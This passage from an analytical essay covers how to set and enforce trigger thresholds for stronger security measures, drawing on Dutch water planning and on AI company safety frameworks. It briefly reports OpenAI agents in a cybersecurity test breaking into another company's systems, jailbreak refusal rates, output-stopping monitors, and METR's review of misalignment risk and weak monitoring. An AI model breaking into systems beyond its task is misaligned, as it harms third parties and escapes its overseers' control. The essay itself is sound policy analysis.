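| Moderate (15 percent) | 11 percent | Reversible preparation, such as draft laws, trained inspectors and larger medical stocks | 10 percent |
| Strong (5 percent) | 27 percent | Limited central powers over one technology, with an expiry date | 20 percent |
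| Several independent strong signals | Over 85 percent | Broader central powers, if local defenses cannot cope | 50 percent |

At a 50 percent threshold, two independent strong signals can justify a general central authority, but a single one can't because it leaves the danger less likely than not.

The grades suit a single test better than ongoing monitoring, because false alarms accumulate when analysts run a new test every year. A cumulative method with a fixed false-alarm rate would be safer for signposts that analysts check repeatedly.

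Graded responses make the first error less harmful and allow time to correct it, but each step can also make the next one easier. For example, once inspectors are trained, they may lobby for inspections. Every step therefore needs its own condition for stepping down, with some gap between the thresholds for stepping up and down so that small changes don't cause repeated switching.

### Temporary and lasting leads for offense

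Even a correct alarm can lead to the wrong switch if the danger is about to pass. Attackers may get a *temporary lead* by adopting a new tool first, then lose it when defenders catch up. A *lasting lead* comes from something defenders can't change by adopting the same tools, such as a weapon that spreads faster than any possible response. In the earlier model of software flaws, attackers did best when both sides were moderately skilled, so their lead was temporary.

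Suppose that while offense leads, a plural society has a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year. A central authority cuts that to 0.5 percent but has a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe itself. Both arrangements can start at once, and attacks stop being dangerous when the lead ends. With these invented figures, the total risks are:

| Arrangement | Lead lasts 3 years | Lead lasts 30 years |
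|---|---|---|
| Stay plural | 14 percent | 79 percent |
| Central authority that lasts 30 years | 46 percent | 53 percent |
| Central authority that closes when the lead ends | 7 percent | 53 percent |

An authority is the best response to a short lead if it closes on time, and by far the worst if people can't close it. But an authority that took four years to build would arrive after a three-year lead had ended, and would only add its own risks.

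At first the two kinds of lead look the same. Xie and colleagues note that change detection has become harder partly because many real changes are transient or keep developing after they begin. Officials therefore have to continue testing after the alarm, and these observations would help them tell which kind of lead they face:

| What to observe | Suggests a temporary lead | Suggests a lasting lead |
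|---|---|---|
| Last year's attack tools against this year's defenses | Mostly fail | Still succeed |
| Time from a new attack to a working defense | Getting shorter | Steady or getting longer |
| Defenders with the newest tools and enough money | Stop most attacks | Do little better than others |
| Best defense in a laboratory, at any price | Works, and people are installing it | Nobody has one |

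Mixed results are likely. A defense may work in the laboratory but take 20 years to install, leaving attackers with a lead that is temporary but long enough to be deadly. The right response might then be to spend more on installation and keep the dangerous materials under central control until it is finished.

How long a lead has held is also evidence of whether it will last. Suppose officials think there is an 80 percent chance that a lead is temporary, and that half of all temporary leads end within any two-year period. If the lead survives two years, the chance that it is lasting rises from 20 to 33 percent. After four years it is 50 percent, and after six it is 67 percent. But waiting for this evidence is risky, because a plural society facing a 5 percent yearly risk of catastrophe would have a 26 percent chance of one over those six years.

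Direct tests would be faster. AISI could run GPT-6.2 Astra again in 2028 against a computer network protected with that year's tools and staff. If it usually failed, its 2026 lead over defenders was probably temporary. Testers would then also have to try the best attack tools of 2028, because defenders may keep learning to stop older tools while remaining vulnerable to new ones.

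## Who reads the signposts and whether anyone acts on them

Tests like these protect people only if somebody runs them, reports the results honestly and has the authority to respond. Suppose a trigger works only if testers collect the data, analysts report it accurately, decision-makers meet, and they vote to act. If each step has an independent 90 percent chance of happening, the trigger works only about 66 percent of the time, even if planners set it at the right value.

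### Technical and political signposts

Dutch water planners have found it hard to get people to name a trigger value. Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017), in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, studied the Delta Programme's plans for the IJsselmeer and a neighboring lake, western Europe's largest freshwater reservoir. They interviewed people from water authorities, the programme, a nature organization and a farming organization.

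The interviewees easily listed assumptions that might fail but could quantify almost none of them. One proposed trigger was that the lake "frequently" supplied less water than the region required, but nobody had defined "frequently" or agreed on how much water the region could fairly claim. The only exact values were those that politicians had already settled, such as a 20-centimeter water reserve, or those that interest groups used to argue their case. Nobody gave intermediate values that would show whether the lake was approaching a trigger.

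Hermans and colleagues explain part of the difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of signpost. A *technical signpost* shows whether planners have understood the outside world and the system they manage. A *political signpost* shows whether people are carrying out the plan and achieving its objectives. Scientists can work out which river flow would leave the lake too low, but only politicians can decide how much crop damage is acceptable. Officials may prefer not to name a figure, because vagueness leaves them more options.

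Security needs both expert and political judgment. A panel of experts can estimate how many groups could cause mass casualties, but its expertise cannot settle whether a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per century is acceptable. If politicians leave that question to the panel, the experts make a political choice they were not elected to make. Politicians who answer it vaguely can always claim that the trigger has not fired.

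The people who need the information often don't have it. Local operators see what is happening to the water, but ministries make the large decisions. Monitoring also costs the local bodies money and may not benefit them, so Hermans and colleagues recommend giving those who supply data something in return. For example, a hospital that reports unusual infections could get free genetic sequencing.

One option is to divide the work as the Delta Programme does, where specialists in the Signal Group judge which new findings matter to the plan and the people responsible for the programme decide what to do about them. A similar group for security would face stronger pressure, because many security experts work for companies or agencies that would gain or lose a great deal from its judgments.

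### How people get around a trigger

Hermans and colleagues describe a water company that required central approval for any replacement above a certain cost. Its engineers ordered the parts separately to keep each order below the limit. This avoided paperwork and kept the system reliable, but the company paid more, and a manager who counted only large orders would have undercounted the replacements. A rule that required licenses for laboratories with more than ten dangerous machines would similarly encourage owners to open several laboratories with nine each.

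Publishing a trigger can also speed up the danger it measures. If governments announce that they will ban a technology once 100 groups have it, other groups have a reason to get it before the ban. In the earlier example, pluralistic security failed at 3,200 groups, the number doubled every year, and lead time and reporting delay totaled five years, so the trigger was 100. If the announcement makes the number triple every year instead, the trigger should be $3{,}200/3^5$, or about 13. Planners need to estimate how fast the quantity will grow after they publish the trigger. They can also remove much of the reward for rushing by applying the ban to anyone who acquires the technology after the announcement.

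People who want a switch have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, which weakens honest warnings too when listeners can't tell the two apart. Suppose honest experts would report a danger 90 percent of the time if it were real and 5 percent of the time if it were not. A warning from one of them would have a likelihood ratio of 18 and would raise a 2 percent probability of danger to 27 percent. If a third of the experts would report danger whatever they found, a warning from a randomly chosen expert would have a ratio of about 2.5 and would raise the probability to only about 5 percent.

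Keeping the trigger secret would make it harder to manipulate, but nobody could check whether officials had obeyed it. A better approach is to publish the standard and keep only the exact test questions secret, as school examiners do.

### Measures that go stale

A measure can stop tracking the danger even if nobody manipulates it. Regulators have used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, as a signpost for its abilities. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations for extra requirements on general-purpose models, and the US government's AI Diffusion Framework had one of $10^{26}$ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

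Compute was a sensible choice at first because training took large amounts of scarce computing power and energy, which regulators could track, and the amount roughly predicted what a model would be able to do (Caputo, 2025). According to Epoch AI, when the EU drafted its law, 90 to 99 percent of training compute went into *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get many of their gains from other methods, such as *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

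According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. A trigger at $10^{26}$ operations would have missed these models, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability.

Such a gap grows every year. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability fourfold a year. An ability that took $10^{26}$ operations would take about $6\times10^{24}$ two years later, which is below even the European threshold. A compute threshold meant to mark a fixed ability has to fall at the same rate. But a lower threshold covers many more models, and Kumar and Manning already expected 103 to 306 models to exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

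In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) concluded that smaller, unmonitored computing centers may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. This is worrying for international agreements because many proposals rely on monitoring large centers. Another user replied that McCandlish had written about "most" of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more computing power.

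Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a newer measure, *pretraining loss*, in November 2026. It shows how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so a lower loss means a better model. Developers would commit not to go below an agreed loss until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. The proposal includes a condition for lifting the limit, which many triggers lack.

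In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), considers loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for general capability. A limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

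Companies could also manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text worse, so it would look weaker than it was. They still support the limit as one part of a larger system, because a number is harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe.

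Measures of what AI does inside companies would cover some of the gaps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Outsiders can't observe any of these without the company's help.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

AI companies' safety rules provide a recent test of whether people act on a threshold they set in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

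The required response was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal advisory group would make recommendations, company leaders would decide, and a board committee would oversee them.

OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, find that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the new version as not much of a commitment and notes that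 OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical abilities.

The threshold became relevant in the summer of 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test break into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face |
| August 7 | OpenAI cannot rule out that a different model, Astra, is at the Critical level, and pauses Astra work that does not meet new security controls |
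| August 18 | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | It restarts a large training run |
| September 1 | It rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI told the public within a day that it could no longer rule out the Critical level, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covered, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

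But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that smaller-scale development of Astra continued under stricter controls. The two-week pause also followed the Hugging Face break-in, so it is weak evidence that the threshold alone would have stopped any training.

OpenAI announced the Critical rating in the same statement as its finding that the safeguards were sufficient, so Astra never officially had the rating without the safeguards. This timing may reflect good preparation, since under the framework staff are supposed to start work on safeguards before a formal rating. It also means a company can largely avoid a halt by choosing when to make the rating official.

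OpenAI said it released Astra because the model had several layers of protection, only a small group of testers would initially get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and defenders needed such tools. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts with the same odds would still have a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also relied on automated monitoring and account restrictions. It published no failure rate at which it would have judged the whole system inadequate, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

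The rules were also changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the thresholds, although the company had already planned to update it. On the same day, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided that team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders all reported to the head of safety.

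OpenAI later released a second model rated Critical, GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI concluded that its own network tests supported the rating for both models. The threshold now influences how much protection a model gets, but reaching it no longer stops development.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The usual argument for such a change is that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. OpenAI's clause about rivals addresses the same risk.

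Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning its promise as the danger grew. In November, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web, and counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

The argument about rivals may be correct, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the commitments. A promise to stop is useful to other people mainly when it is hard to keep, and they can't plan around a promise the company may withdraw then. A conditional promise might last longer. For example, a company could agree to pause whenever three named rivals also paused and outside inspectors could confirm it.

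### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders cannot check any such promise without access to the evidence. In October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

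A risk that is low because models have limited abilities will not stay low if those abilities keep growing. Anyone using METR's conclusion as a signpost would need a new review whenever a much stronger model appears.

Both companies have since given independent evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

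Redactions can remove most of the evidence the public would need to judge an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that important evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves. A government evaluator with the right to see the redacted parts could provide a second opinion without publishing them.

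METR's presence at both companies makes them easier to compare. But if METR's methods miss a problem, two reassuring reports could be wrong for the same reason. The companies also chose to grant this access and could presumably withdraw it.

### Triggers in law

Legislation could bind every company at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

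The waiting period would start without anyone having to prove that a disaster was close. AISI took five months to build its hardest test network, so a 90-day wait would be enough to run existing tests but perhaps not to design new ones. The law would also need a measure of "much stronger" that does not become outdated, as training compute did.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The phrase means that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. If compliance cost every company \$50 million, for example, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with \$50 billion in revenue and 10 percent for one with \$500 million. A rule that stopped everyone near the present frontier could also protect the leading companies' position.

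Sacks's accusation is a good reason to examine who benefits from each clause, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary or that the plan would fail to reduce it. Legislators could lower the cost for smaller companies by paying for the tests with a fee on the largest ones. They also shouldn't let any company choose the measure or threshold applied to its rivals.

National laws would still not cover developers in other countries. OpenAI supports compatible international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop. An international agreement on this cannot work as a trigger until the countries also decide who takes the measurements and who can order the stop.

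### What a complete trigger includes

The following wholly invented example adapts these lessons to security. It describes a plan to place a dangerous kind of laboratory equipment under central control.

| Part of the trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Two institutes with separate funding and sources estimate how many groups could misuse the equipment |
| Value | Either estimate reaches 100 groups |
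| Decision-maker | The health minister, who must respond within 30 days |
| Default action | Licensing starts on day 31 unless parliament votes to stop it, and ends after two years unless parliament renews it |
| Revision | Outside experts review the measure every year and run any replacement beside the old one for 12 months |
| Changing the value | The minister publishes the reasons, and the new value takes effect a year later |

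Having two institutes makes it harder for one organization to hide or exaggerate the danger. Acting on either estimate will produce more false alarms than requiring both, but this is tolerable here because licensing does limited harm and ends automatically. A missing estimate should be treated like a central authority's refused audit and count as if it had reached 100.

A default action removes one point where the trigger can fail. In the four-step example, if the response starts automatically unless decision-makers vote against it, a canceled meeting no longer prevents it, and the chance that the trigger works rises from 66 to 73 percent. OpenAI uses such defaults internally. If its staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds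 of an order. *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that output from OpenAI's frontier research models also stops if that system breaks down.

Defaults suit actions that people can easily reverse. A broad central authority should never start automatically, because a false alarm could do lasting harm, and it should expire by default.

Revising the measure every year involves a trade-off. Hermans and colleagues warn that frequent changes make the people who supply the data tired and cynical, while a system that never changes can become routine and produce untrustworthy figures. Running the old and new measures together for a year lets analysts see whether the danger changed or only the way of counting it.

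The delay before a new value takes effect stops officials from raising the threshold just as the estimate approaches it. They might have a good reason to change it, as London's planners did when they moved the Thames Barrier decision ten years earlier and published the longer lead time that prompted the change. A government can still ask parliament for a vote if it wants to act sooner, but if it wants to act later, it has to explain why and follow the existing trigger until the new value takes effect.
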